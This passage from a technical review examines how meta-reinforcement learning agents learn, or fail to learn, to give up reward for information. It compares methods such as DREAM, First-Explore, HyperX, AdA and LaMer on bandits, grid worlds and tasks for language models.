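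Krazy World also shows how exploring can have a downside even when no reward is at stake. Stadie and colleagues expected an efficient agent to step on a death square exactly once, learn its colour and then avoid it. In an unscored episode, that death doesn't lower the score, but it ends the episode, so the agent loses the steps it could have used to explore other squares.

### Learning to explore and learning to use the result

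Exploration raises the score only if a later policy uses what the agent found, and early in training no such policy exists. In the example of the safe and unknown arms, with the first of two pulls unscored, exploring scored higher only because the agent then stayed with the unknown arm if it was good and left it if it was bad. If a half-trained agent instead repeats its first choice, the second pull earns 0.3 on average after exploring and 0.5 after playing safe. Exploring then lowers the score by 0.2 even though the first pull is unscored, so training pushes the agent away from the unknown arm.

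Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, describe a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot chef can't learn to cook until it has found the ingredients, but it gets credit for finding them only if it can already cook with them. If it searches well but cooks badly, the failure counts against the search. Training then produces less informative searches, which makes cooking still harder to learn.

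The damage has been measured in a one-step bandit with $A$ actions and $A$ possible tasks. In the exploring episode, one special action reveals the task and the others reveal nothing. In the exploiting episode, only the action that matches the task gives a reward of 1. Exploring forfeits no reward, and an outsider can easily see that the best strategy is to take the special action and then the matching one.

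With $A=8$ and random actions during training, an agent that learns both parts from the final reward can learn about a particular task only if training draws that task, the agent takes the special action, and it then takes the matching action. This happens in one trial out of 512 on average, and it must happen at least once for each of the eight tasks. Meanwhile, the uninformative actions look acceptable because blind guessing after them earns 1/8 on average.

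A learner that can judge the exploring action separately needs far fewer samples. If training tells it which task it is in, it can check whether the exploring episode revealed the task, and the special action passes that check the first time it occurs. Liu and colleagues prove the difference for a longer version, in which both the revealing behaviour and the paying behaviour are sequences of $H$ actions. The number of samples needed is at most of the order

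$$|\mathcal A|^{H}\log|\mathcal A|^{H}$$

for their method, and at least of the order

$$|\mathcal A|^{2H}\,|\mathcal M|\,\log|\mathcal A|^{H}$$

for RL², where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $|\mathcal M|$ the number of tasks. The gap is a factor of $|\mathcal A|^H|\mathcal M|$, which grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. The version of RL² in this proof trains its exploring episode purely on the later reward, so the bound concerns unscored exploration, and charging for early rewards plays no part in it.

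The proof covers an agent that chooses actions uniformly at random and uses a lookup table instead of a neural network. Liu and colleagues also simulated agents that mostly take the best-looking action, and found that this made their method faster and RL² slower. A network that generalises between tasks might depend much less on chance than the table does, but their larger experiments suggest that generalisation is often not enough.

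### DREAM pays the explorer for information

Their method, DREAM, avoids the problem by training two policies on two different scores. It works as follows:

1. Training gives every task a unique label $\mu$, which can be an arbitrary number.
2. An encoder turns the label into a code $z$, and an exploitation policy learns to earn task reward with $z$ as an input. It can therefore learn to cook in kitchen 12 without having to search it first.
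3. The encoder pays a price for every bit of information about the label that $z$ contains. It maximises the expected return minus $\lambda I(z;\mu)$, where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells about another. This is an information bottleneck, and it removes details that don't help, such as the colour of the walls.
4. A decoder $q$ learns to guess $z$ from the exploration so far, and the exploration policy earns reward for improving that guess.

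The label of a new kitchen has no useful information, so at test time the explorer searches first, the decoder turns the search into a code, and the exploitation policy acts on that code.

The explorer's reward for a step is

$$r_t^{\text{exp}}=\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\frac{q(z\mid\tau_{:t+1})}{q(z\mid\tau_{:t})}\right]-c,$$

where $\tau_{:t}$ is everything it has observed up to step $t$ and $c$ is a small penalty per step. The fraction compares the probability of the right code after the step with its probability before. DREAM therefore pays its explorer for information directly, as it arrives, and the explorer doesn't have to wait for a successful dinner to learn that opening the cupboard was useful. The task's own rewards are absent from this score. But the penalty $c$ puts a price back on exploring, because a step that yields less than $c$ in information lowers the explorer's total.

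Liu and colleagues tested this on grid worlds with 20 steps per episode, where the agent has one episode to explore and is scored on the next. In one world, four coloured buses lead to four possible goals, and each task assigns the destinations differently. The agent loses 0.1 at every step until it reaches the current goal, which gives a reward of 1. Walking there is possible but slow. There are $4!=24$ ways to assign the destinations. With an ideal decoder, the first ride leaves 6 and gives the explorer a reward of $\ln 4\approx1.39$, the second leaves 2 and gives $\ln3\approx1.10$, and the third leaves 1 and gives $\ln2\approx0.69$. A fourth ride would reveal nothing new and would incur the penalty. DREAM's explorer learned to ride three of the four buses, and in the scored episode the agent took the right bus straight to the goal.

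E-RL² did no better than an agent that doesn't explore. It rarely tried the coloured buses during the unscored episode, and it walked to the goal in the scored one. The result was the same in a second version of the world, where touching a map reveals every destination at once. E-RL² did not learn to visit the map as DREAM did, although the visit would not have reduced its scored reward.

In a cooking task, three fridges each held one of four ingredients, and the recipe called for two ingredients in the right order. The agent could identify a fridge's ingredient only by picking it up, and picking up a wrong one carried a penalty of 0.25. DREAM checked every fridge while exploring. E-RL² checked them only some of the time, and its return was 3.8 times lower than DREAM's and only slightly above that of no exploration. Raw rewards would make the better explorer look worse here, because checking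 every fridge can incur several penalties that don't count toward the training score.

The clearest example of the trap is a three-dimensional room with a sign behind a barrier that says red, green or blue. The instructions ask for a key or a block, and the agent must bring the one in the colour on the sign. The reward is 1 for the right object and $-1$ for a wrong one. An agent that hasn't read the sign and picks a colour at random would average $-1/3$, so it does better to avoid all the objects and earn 0, but then it has no use for the sign. All the methods that learned both exploration and the task from the final reward came to avoid the objects, with returns close to zero. Only DREAM learned to walk around the barrier and read the sign. According to a blog post from Stanford AI Lab, it did so even in a version where the agent observed no rewards while exploring.

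Scoring exploration and exploitation separately seems to matter more than having the task labels, which DREAM used in training and E-RL² didn't. Liu and colleagues also tested IMPORT, a method that uses the labels but trains exploring and exploiting together. It did no better than E-RL² on the buses and the map, and worse on the cooking task. E-RL² probably did well in Krazy World because an agent there can use a discovery at once, by collecting another goal or stepping around a death square, so even a poor policy gains something from knowing more. The sign and the map don't help an agent until it has learned a fairly specific way to use them.

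Beck and colleagues point out a further drawback of masking: it makes rewards sparser, so the outer loop has less to learn from. They think it may still help when a steady flow of small early rewards would otherwise keep the agent from looking for something better. They also note that DREAM needs the task labels and may do poorly when the agent can't explore enough before scoring begins, most obviously when every episode counts. The Stanford post describes a workaround for that case. DREAM ignores the rewards of the first episode, explores, and tries to make up the loss later. The post calls the results surprisingly good. The scored record of such an agent would show a real loss, although the explorer was never trained to weigh that loss against the later gain.

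### Steps spent on one question are lost to another

The bus world also contained grey buses, which led to places that were useless for every goal. When Liu and colleagues removed the information bottleneck, the code $z$ had to describe the grey buses too, and the explorer received as much reward for learning about those as about the coloured ones. It spent its steps on grey buses and ran out of time before it had tried all the coloured ones, so its returns in the scored episode were low. The wasted rides did not directly reduce the scored reward, but they took up steps in which the agent could have learned something useful.

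In the map and cooking worlds, which had no such distractions, DREAM did about equally well with and without the bottleneck. An agent with unlimited steps could ride every bus and lose nothing. Theoretical work on exploration without rewards focuses on the scarcity of steps. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measures performance by how many episodes an agent needs before it can plan well for any reward function it is later given.

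Large language models face the same scarcity, and recent tests suggest that they often handle it badly. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a fixed number of queries and scored only the best value found, so a bad query used up one of the queries but did not lower the score. In one task, the values were hidden in a tree where some branches started well and then levelled off, while others started low and rose to the highest values. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 0.58 of the maximum, while a simple random search that favoured promising branches reached 0.94. With 60 queries, the figures were 0.77 and 0.97.

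Each model was told to maximise the best value it found, but it would often follow a branch to the end whether or not the branch was any good. JafariRaviz and colleagues split the budget into several independent runs and kept the best result. They had proved that this can't help an optimal searcher on these tasks, yet it consistently helped the models, so a single run was using its queries poorly. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, these models had not trained on this scoring rule, so the result is weak evidence about what unscored exploration does in training. It does show that removing the penalty for bad queries in a test doesn't make a model use its queries well.

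*ExplorationBench* (2026) separates exploration from scoring more strictly. Ten newer models explored an invented programming language with a misleading manual for four rounds, then attempted 70 new tasks without access to the environment. Claude Opus 5 solved 3.8% of tasks before exploring and 89.0% afterward in its best run, but finished at 49.0% in its worst. Kimi K3 ranged from 5.7% to 79.0%. In 6 of the 30 runs, the final score was at least 3 points below an earlier one, so additional exploration can leave a model worse off even when the exploration is unscored.

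### Free play and the dropped cube

So far, each exploring episode has ended with a reset that put the kitchen back in order, whatever the agent had done. Gwern Branwen's *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents* (2023) proposes unscored exploration with no reset afterward. Training sets all rewards to zero for the first $n$ steps of every episode, and then the same episode continues with its normal rewards. A warehouse robot would start up, move its arm for a few minutes to learn how it responds, and begin work.

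Branwen's main example is Dactyl, a robot hand that learned in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube. Each episode began with the cube already in the hand, and dropping it brought a penalty and ended the episode. Stretching and shaking the fingers might have taught the system a lot about the particular hand it was controlling, but these movements would also have dropped the cube, so the system had a strong incentive to avoid them. Branwen suggests that this is why such systems seem to do little deliberate exploration, although they adapt well to what they happen to observe.

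Free play removes the early penalty, but the cube can still fall, and a hand can't turn a cube that lies on the floor. Branwen considers four ways to deal with this:

- **Change nothing.** The agent loses the later rewards for turning the cube, so it learns to explore only as far as it can without dropping it.
- **Reset the environment after free play.** This allows the most exploration but works only in simulation.
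- **Tell the agent when it is in free play.** Training can then include long free periods with resets, and a real robot can run with a short, restricted one or none.
- **Randomise the length of the free period.** Some episodes have none, and the agent has to infer from the rewards whether it is in one.

Giving early rewards zero weight doesn't make an agent indifferent to all early damage, because lasting damage lowers later rewards that do count. A reset removes the damage before it can affect those rewards. An agent trained with resets learns that dropping a cube has no consequences, which is wrong for a real hand, so the signal about free play is important here.

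For the random version, Branwen suggests no free period in half of the episodes and a short one in the others, typically around 3% of an episode, or about ten seconds of a five-minute game of robot soccer. The agent therefore can't know at the start whether its rewards count. In the two-arm example, the first pull counts half the time, so trying the unknown arm gives up 0.1 in expected score and gains 0.15 on each later pull. As the zeros continue, the agent can become more confident that it is in a free period and take greater risks.

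This inference works only if the task normally produces rewards at almost every step. In the room with the sign, nearly every step gives zero reward anyway, so the agent could infer very little from a run of zeros. Branwen's proposal also has the chicken-and-egg problem, because the agent must learn what to do in free play from later reward. The proposal deliberately adds no bonus for information, which avoids rewarding the agent for learning useless facts but also rules out the remedy that worked in DREAM.

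Branwen wrote that apparently no one had tried the idea, but E-RL² had done something close to it five years earlier, with whole unscored episodes and a reset after each. No published experiment appears to have tried an unscored period of random length inside a single episode. In *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025), the agent instead decides when to stop testing arms, and then keeps pulling the one it predicts to be best.

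### Penalties don't restrain an unscored explorer

Designers often try to make an agent safe by giving it a negative reward for dangerous actions. If early rewards don't count, neither do early penalties. Suppose a trial has ten pulls, only the first is unscored, and the first try of the unknown arm has a 5% chance of breaking something, with a penalty of 100. The expected penalty is 5, and exploring gains $9\times0.15=1.35$ on the later pulls. If the penalty counted, the agent should leave the arm alone. With a weight of zero, it should try the arm even if the penalty were a million. The agent still observes the penalty, so it can learn to avoid the action, but only after something has broken.

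*First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023), which trains an explorer only on how well the next exploiting episode goes, acknowledges this limitation. A chef robot trying a new recipe in a real home might damage the kitchen or endanger people while exploring, even if those mistakes earn negative rewards. The paper suggests adding a separate safety penalty to the explorer's own score. In the example above, the penalty would have to exceed 27 to keep the agent away from the unknown arm, because $0.05\times27=1.35$. With more scored pulls to come, the information would be worth more, so the penalty would have to be larger.

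A fixed limit on harm removes the need to weigh harm against the value of information. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) studies an agent that explores without any reward signal but must keep its expected safety cost below a set threshold in every episode. The paper makes this possible by assuming that the agent starts with a policy already known to be safe. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen may not have such a policy, because it may still have to find out which actions are safe.

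## When every reward counts, do agents learn to give up reward for information?

Under cumulative scoring, the best policy gives up reward for information whenever the expected later gain exceeds the loss. Training has produced agents that do this in some experiments but not in others.

An early agent learned to give up reward for information. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, much like RL², on a bandit with eleven arms and five pulls per trial. One of the first ten arms, chosen at random for each trial, gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the best arm, so a reward of 0.2 pointed to arm 2. On the first pull, the eleventh arm had an expected reward of 0.55 and each of the others 1.4, so choosing it meant giving up 0.85. Every reward counted,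 with a discount factor of 0.8 per pull. The trained agent pulled the informative arm once and the best arm four times, for an average undiscounted total of 20.55. An agent that searched through the ten ordinary arms instead would average 11.

### How training can teach an agent not to explore

Ben Norman and Jeff Clune, whose *First-Explore, then Exploit* appeared in 2023 and again in 2024 with updated results, argue that agents trained on cumulative reward often get stuck before they reach such a policy. They expect this when two conditions hold: exploring gives up immediate reward, and it pays off only if the agent then uses what it found reliably. The failure has four steps:

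1. At the start of training, the network acts more or less at random, so it can't reliably use anything it learns about a task.
2. Trials with more exploration therefore earn less than trials with less.
3. The outer loop responds by making exploration less likely.
4. An agent that no longer explores has no information to practise on, so it never learns to use any.

This is the chicken-and-egg problem of Liu and colleagues with an added penalty, because exploring now also lowers the score directly.

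One of Norman and Clune's tasks shows how strongly training can push an agent away from exploration. It is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls per trial. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of the other nine has a mean reward that is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and stays fixed during the trial, and each pull adds some noise. The best of the nine gives about 1.5 per pull on average, three times as much as the first arm. But an untrained agent that pulls arms at random collects only about 5 per trial, while one that pulls only the first arm collects 50. Training can raise the score tenfold just by shifting the agent towards the first arm, and the more the agent shifts, the less experience it gets of the others.

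How easily an agent falls into the trap depends on how reliably it must act on what it learns before exploring increases its total reward. In Wang and colleagues' bandit, acting on the clue yields 3.6 more reward per pull than picking one of the ten ordinary arms at random. Even with the discount, an agent recovers the 0.85 it gave up if it acts on the clue in about 10% of its later pulls. Wang and colleagues also gave the network a bonus for varying its choices, which they reduced to zero during training. The bonus probably kept the agent pulling the informative arm long enough to learn what that arm's reward meant.

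### The same task with and without a cost

Norman and Clune tested their explanation with two pairs of tasks. In each pair, agents must give up reward at first to explore in one version but not in the other. For the bandit, they lowered the first arm's reward from 0.5 to 0, which is also the expected reward of an untried arm.

They compared their own method, First-Explore, with RL² and two of its successors. VariBAD, from Zintgraf and colleagues, trains one network to estimate which task the agent is in and another to act on that estimate. In a small grid world, it explored almost optimally, at worst 14% below the best possible result, but Hoppmann and Scholz point out that nobody has shown this for more complex tasks. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2020) extended variBAD into HyperX by adding two bonuses to the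 training reward. The agent earns one for reaching unfamiliar combinations of situation and belief, and the other for visiting places where its model of the task makes poor predictions. Both bonuses shrink during training, so by the end only the task's own rewards count.

These are the average total rewards per trial:

| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, first arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | not reported | not reported |
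| Bandit, first arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Treasure rooms, values from 0 to 2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Treasure rooms, values from −4 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Ray Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

When the first arm paid 0.5, four of the five RL² training runs learned to pull only that arm and earned exactly 50. The average across all five was 56.1, so the fifth must have earned about 80. RL² did far worse than when the first arm paid 0, even though raising one arm's payoff can't make any fixed sequence of pulls earn less. Two classical bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling (which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best), earned about the same in both versions, with 116.8 and 123.3 when the first arm paid 0.5.

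RL² learned to give up some reward when the first arm gave a reward of 0. An agent that always took the arm with the highest estimate would settle on the first one that kept looking better than 0. By a rough calculation, such arms give about 1 per pull, so the agent's total would stay below 100. RL² reached 117.9, so it had evidently passed up decent arms to look for better ones. The first few pulls in this version required giving up no reward, so the agent could learn how to use information before it had to give up reward to get it.

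Norman and Clune left variBAD and HyperX out of the bandit comparison because both performed badly even when the first arm gave a reward of 0. They suspect that the methods, designed for small sets of distinct tasks, had trouble with a continuous range of rewards. If so, these results don't show whether losing reward deters an agent from exploring.

The treasure rooms are grids of 9 by 9 squares with eight objects at unknown positions. The agent starts in the middle, sees only its own coordinates, and has nine steps per episode and ten episodes per trial. It collects an object by stepping on it, and the objects return for the next episode. Their values are spread evenly between a lower limit $\rho$ and 2. Every object is worth collecting when $\rho=0$, but when $\rho=-4$, two thirds of them have negative values and the average value is −1.

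Norman and Clune worked out when it pays to step on an unknown object. If the agent goes back $n$ times to an object that turned out to be good, and never to a bad one, the expected total is

$$\frac{\rho+2}{2}+n\,\frac{2}{2-\rho}.$$

The first term is the average value of an unknown object. The second is the chance that the object is good, multiplied by the number of returns, since a good object is worth 1 on average. With $\rho=-4$, the total is $-1+n/3$, so exploring increases total reward only if the agent can expect more than three returns. Nine episodes remain after the first, so it must go back to good objects more than a third of the time, compared with only 10% in the bandit with the informative arm. RL² and variBAD hardly moved. HyperX moved more, but mostly onto squares it had already visited.

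Ray Maze is a harder task, in which the agent navigates a maze using 15 distance readings. Each maze has three goals, and each goal gives a reward of 1 with 30% probability and −1 otherwise. An episode yields at most one goal reward. The first visit to a goal therefore has an expected reward of −0.4, and each later episode adds 0.3 on average if the agent remembers whether the goal was good. With three more episodes, exploring gains 0.5 overall, and the best possible policy averages at most 0.64 per trial. RL² and variBAD learned to spin on the spot in all their runs, and most HyperX agents did roughly the same. Ray Maze has no version in which agents can explore without giving up reward, so these failures could also reflect the difficulty of the maze.

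First-Explore outperformed the other methods even when exploring didn't require giving up reward. It uses a different kind of network and a different training method, so some of its lead has other causes. Comparing how each of the other methods performed in the two versions of a task gives better evidence. VariBAD earned 86% as much reward as First-Explore in the rooms without traps and 10% as much in the rooms with them.

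### Was staying still a mistake?

An agent that never explores may have gotten stuck on a worse policy during training, or it may have found the best policy for the score it was trained on. Norman and Clune report that longer training doesn't help. RL² and variBAD settled on staying still almost immediately, and HyperX reached the same result whether they trained it for a tenth of the usual time or ten times as long. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because an agent that has found the best policy wouldn't improve with more training either.

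The discount could determine whether exploring raises the training score. Norman and Clune reported undiscounted totals, but they trained the other methods on the treasure rooms with the published code's default grid-world settings. Their paper doesn't give the discount. Zintgraf and colleagues list a discount of 0.95 per step for both variBAD and RL² in their own grid world. If the treasure-room agents used the same value, and it applied across the whole trial, a reward nine steps later counted only 63% as much as an immediate one. Nine returns, one per episode, would then count as much as 1.7 immediate ones, or about 2.5 if the agent could make the first return on the next step. Both figures are below the break-even point of 3, so the best policy for that training score would be to stay still, as RL² and variBAD did.

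This explanation doesn't cover every result. For HyperX, the grid-world discount is 0.98, which makes nine returns worth about 4.0. Trying an unknown object would still add 0.35 to the training score, compared with 2 if nothing were discounted. Norman and Clune also tried milder traps. With $\rho=-2\sqrt2\approx-2.8$, exploring is worthwhile if the later returns are worth more than one undiscounted return, which is true even at a discount of 0.95. RL² earned 0.4 there, variBAD 0.7 and HyperX 0.8, while First-Explore earned 4.4. RL², variBAD and HyperX therefore missed a lot of reward that their own training score would have counted.

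The bandit gives the clearest evidence of a trap. Trying one unknown arm for one pull gives up 0.5 reward but gains an average of at least 0.13 on each later pull, even allowing for the noise. The total gain exceeds the loss at any discount factor above about 0.8. Unless the runs used an unusually low discount factor, the four that pulled only the first arm missed a better policy. The run that earned about 80 shows that RL² could find one, at least occasionally.

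### The mountain that HyperX learned to climb

Zintgraf and colleagues had already warned in the HyperX paper that existing methods can fail "if exploratory behaviour is penalised in the short term", so the problem was somewhat better recognised than Norman and Clune claim. They also report a case in which an agent overcame it.

In this task, called Treasure Mountain, a treasure lies somewhere on a circle, and the agent has a single episode of 100 steps to find it. The agent can walk around the circle until it reaches the treasure, or first climb to the top of a mountain in the middle, where it can see the treasure's location. Each step near the treasure earns a reward of 10, and each step away from it brings a penalty of at least 5. The penalty is up to 0.5 larger on the mountain, so the climb adds about 2 in total. But the climb can help the agent reach the treasure sooner, and each step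 saved adds 15 to its total reward.

VariBAD and RL² always learned to walk around the circle. HyperX learned to climb the mountain in all ten training runs. The HyperX agent first explored the circle, then discovered the mountaintop and stayed there, because it received a bonus where its model predicted badly. Its task reward fell during this period while the model learned what the view from the top meant. The agent eventually learned to look and then go straight to the treasure.

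The bonus made it worthwhile to visit the top until the agent could use what it saw there, which blocks the third step of Norman and Clune's trap. By the end of training, the bonus had faded and the agent still climbed, so the task reward alone could sustain the behaviour, although it had not been enough to produce it. When Zintgraf and colleagues used only the bonus for bad predictions, the agent learned to climb in seven runs out of ten. With only the bonus for unfamiliar situations, it never learned to climb, because its early beliefs were uninformative and it soon stopped exploring the mountain.

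Another experiment in the same paper shows that poor beliefs aren't the only cause of such failures. A simulated two-legged runner had to find out whether the task was to run forwards or backwards. Until it had gone a certain distance from the start, it earned nothing for running and received a small penalty for moving. Six existing methods, including RL² and variBAD, earned about zero or slightly less, as did an agent given the exact correct beliefs at every step. That same agent earned 824 when training included the bonus for unfamiliar combinations of situation and belief, which led it to try exploring.

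HyperX had the same bonuses in the treasure rooms but failed there. On the mountain, the penalty was small compared with the reward for using the view correctly, so even clumsy use of it would have increased the agent's total reward. In the treasure rooms, the agent had to be fairly reliable before the bonus faded; otherwise the traps would have pushed it back to staying still. This fits Norman and Clune's view that HyperX deals with rare rewards better than with rewards that discourage exploration, but nobody seems to have tested it by varying the size of the penalty on the mountain.

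### First-Explore makes the trade-off after training

First-Explore gets around the trap by training an explorer and an exploiter, and never asking either to balance the two jobs. During training, the explorer runs an episode, and then the exploiter runs one with everything the explorer has seen so far in its memory. The two share a network except for its last layer, and each learns by imitating its own successes:

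- **The exploiter** imitates those of its episodes that match or beat the best return it has had so far in the trial.
- **The explorer** imitates those of its episodes after which the exploiter beat that best return.

The explorer's own return appears in neither rule, so the traps don't deter it.

Norman and Clune use the total reward only after both policies have finished training. They test combinations that explore for $k$ episodes and exploit for the remaining $n-k$, measure each one's average total reward on new tasks, and keep the $k$ with the highest total. This search takes little compute because it doesn't change the networks. In the treasure rooms with traps, it chose to explore for two episodes and exploit for eight. This combination earned 2.0, slightly more than the 1.78 limit they calculated for an agent that explores perfectly for one episode and then only exploits.

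With the first arm at 0.5, First-Explore's average reward stays close to zero for about ten pulls and then jumps to nearly the best possible level. Over those ten pulls, the agent gives up about 5 in reward compared with pulling the first arm, and the reported total includes this loss. In Ray Maze, its running total also falls well below zero before it rises. Neither policy was trained to weigh the early loss against the later gain, though a reader who saw only these curves would probably conclude that the agent had learned to give up reward for information. That comparison took place in the search over $k$, which selected a single value for every task. An agent that finds an excellent arm on its second pull therefore keeps exploring until the ten pulls are up.

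The combined system does respond to the reward lost by exploring, because the search would choose a smaller $k$ if that loss became too large, but it can't respond within a trial. Norman and Clune suggest adding a learned rule for when to stop exploring, which would let the agent make part of the decision.

### Told to expect one attempt or eight

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team looked for a sacrifice of reward for information in a much larger system. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes their agent, AdA, which they trained with a version of RL² in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. In many of them, the agent has to discover hidden rules, such as which two objects combine into a third. It gets several attempts at each task and receives the number of attempts as an input.

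An agent that expects eight attempts can use the first to find out how things work, so it might score lower on that attempt than an agent that expects only one. The team compared AdA's first-attempt scores under both conditions across a large set of new tasks, and the two curves overlapped almost perfectly.

The team suggests that the behaviour may be optimal for these tasks or may come from the training. AdA trained on the rewards from all attempts, not just the last, and with a discount below 1, which could make it short-sighted. An attempt lasts between 75 and 300 steps, so even a discount close to 1 could considerably reduce the weight of rewards from later attempts.

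Norman and Clune write that AdA "always maximized current episode return" and suggest that it may have trouble forgoing reward. But the equal scores show only that telling AdA the number of attempts didn't change its score on the first one. The scores would also have been equal if AdA ignored the number and gave up some reward to explore in both conditions, or if it explored more when it expected eight attempts but didn't lower its score by doing so. The second could easily happen here, because the agent earns reward only while it meets the task's goal, so it has little reward to give up before it knows how to do that. Eight attempts was also outside AdA's training, where trials had between one and six.

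Telling these possibilities apart would require tasks with a known break-even point. If exploring increases return under the discount used in training and the agent still doesn't explore, a temporary bonus can be added, as in HyperX. If the agent keeps exploring after the bonus is gone and earns more reward than before, it had been stuck on a worse policy. If it goes back to its old behaviour, the result is harder to interpret, because the bonus may have ended before the agent had learned to use what it found. Neither outcome would show that agents of this type have no tendency to give up reward for information, because RL² pulled only the safe arm in one bandit but passed up decent arms in another that differed in a single payoff.

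### Newer results with language models

No one seems to have published an independent replication of Norman and Clune's paired tasks. In the closest recent experiment, *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on five-armed bandits without a safe arm. The models received a summary of how often they had pulled each arm and its average reward. Training trials lasted 50 pulls and counted every reward, while tests lasted 300 pulls.

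Training on the bandit's own rewards raised the larger model's average reward over 300 pulls from 0.79 to 1.01, close to UCB's 1.04. It also made the model greedier. Over the first 50 pulls, the trained model chose the arm with the best average so far 78% of the time, compared with 49% for the untrained model. After pull 150, the trained model never returned to the best arm in 4.7% of trials, compared with none for the untrained model. Chen and colleagues conclude that training produces short-sighted agents, because the few moments when exploring helps are outweighed in training by the many when exploiting helps, and because the algorithm has difficulty crediting an early pull for a much later reward.

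This is a much milder effect than the trap in First-Explore. The tests covered 64 trials, so 4.7% is three trials, and UCB abandoned the best arm just as often. UCB's greedy rate over the first 50 pulls, 83%, was also higher than the trained model's. Much of the exploration that disappeared in training was probably wasted, since the untrained model kept trying poor arms long after it had reason to stop. As in the bandit where the first arm gave a reward of 0, the first pulls didn't sacrifice any reward here, and training on the total reward worked fairly well. But the smaller model didn't improve when it learned from the arms' rewards alone. It did learn when Chen and colleagues rewarded it for matching UCB's choices, which gave it immediate feedback on whether each pull was right.

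The larger model, rewarded for matching UCB, first wrote out the correct formula but made arithmetic mistakes with it, then later settled on its own variant. In UCB's formula, a neglected arm's bonus slowly rises as the total number of pulls grows. In the model's variant, the bonus depends only on how often that arm has been pulled, so it doesn't rise while the arm is neglected. The model earned slightly more than UCB on average, but it abandoned the best arm in 9.4% of trials, twice as often as UCB did.

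Other recent work also reports exploration without any bonus for it. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes agents that gather information in one episode and use it in the next. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports that agents with memory, trained on a purely greedy objective, learned to seek information in bandits and grid worlds, provided the tasks had recurring structure. Neither result contradicts Norman and Clune, whose RL² agents also explored when doing so did not require giving up reward at first.

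Some newer fixes change which rewards count. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) introduces an objective called ReMax, which scores an agent on what it can earn after several tries, on the principle that an agent that can't try again has no reason to explore. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* optionally masks early rewards, which helped on ASearcher, a set of questions that take several rounds of searching to answer.

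## What happens when early attempts count only in part?

A method can weight every attempt equally, score only the last one, or do something in between. Most recent work on the intermediate cases trains language models that get several attempts at the same task. Each method has its own rule for how much an attempt adds to the score, and that rule determines whether a failed first attempt can lead to enough later reward to make up for the loss.

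### Discounting later attempts

In December 2025, *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* introduced LaMer, which trains a model on trials of up to three attempts. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong. The next attempt starts from the same initial state, with the earlier attempts and reflections in the model's context. The trial ends at the first success. A success counts in full on the first attempt, at 0.6 of its full value on the second, and at 0.36 on the third.

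Early attempts therefore count for more, relative to later ones, than they would under equal weights. AdA's training also discounted later attempts, by applying a factor at every step, but the effect is much easier to work out with a single factor per attempt.

Suppose a direct attempt at a task succeeds half the time, however many attempts failed before it. The agent could instead spend its first attempt looking around, which never solves the task but raises the success rate of each later attempt to 0.9. If a success is worth 1 and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the expected scores are

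$$S_{\text{direct}}=0.5+0.25\gamma+0.125\gamma^2,\qquad S_{\text{explore}}=0.9\gamma+0.09\gamma^2.$$

The 0.25 is the chance of failing once and then succeeding, and the 0.125 is the chance of failing twice and then succeeding. Without discounting, exploring scores higher than the other strategy, 0.99 to 0.875. With a discount factor of 0.6, it scores lower, 0.57 to 0.695. The two strategies tie at a discount factor of about 0.80.

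Exploring on the first attempt gives up a 0.5 chance of success. The discount reduces the later gain from exploring but not this initial loss, so LaMer's rule can train an agent to go straight for the goal even when exploring first would solve more tasks.

The discount does not slow learning in the later attempts, though. When training updates an action in the second attempt, it counts that attempt's reward in full and the third attempt's at 0.6. The model can thus learn to use what it found earlier from an undiscounted reward, while its first-attempt actions get only partial credit for that reward.

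### Did LaMer give up early success for later success?

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on three tasks. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle in which the whole board is visible. MineSweeper hides three mines on a 36-square board. Webshop is a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. The strongest conventional method in the comparison, GiGPO, trains on separate single attempts. For each task, GiGPO learned from 24 attempts per update, and LaMer learned from eight trials of up to three attempts each.

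These are the percentages of tasks that each agent solved within one, two and three attempts:

| Task | GiGPO | LaMer |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6, 43.6, 44.1 | 42.4, 52.0, 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0, 54.9, 55.1 | 44.1, 66.4, 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4, 74.6, 75.2 | 67.8, 84.4, 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third. To see whether the exchange raised its own training score, write $P_k$ for the success rate within $k$ attempts. Because a trial stops at the first success, the score (apart from a smaller discount inside each attempt) is

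$$P_1+\gamma(P_2-P_1)+\gamma^2(P_3-P_2)=(1-\gamma)P_1+\gamma(1-\gamma)P_2+\gamma^2P_3.$$

At $\gamma=0.6$, the weights on the three success rates are 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36. On MineSweeper, LaMer therefore scores 0.60 and GiGPO 0.54. Compared with GiGPO, LaMer lost 7.9 points on the first attempt but gained about 14 points, after discounting, on later attempts.

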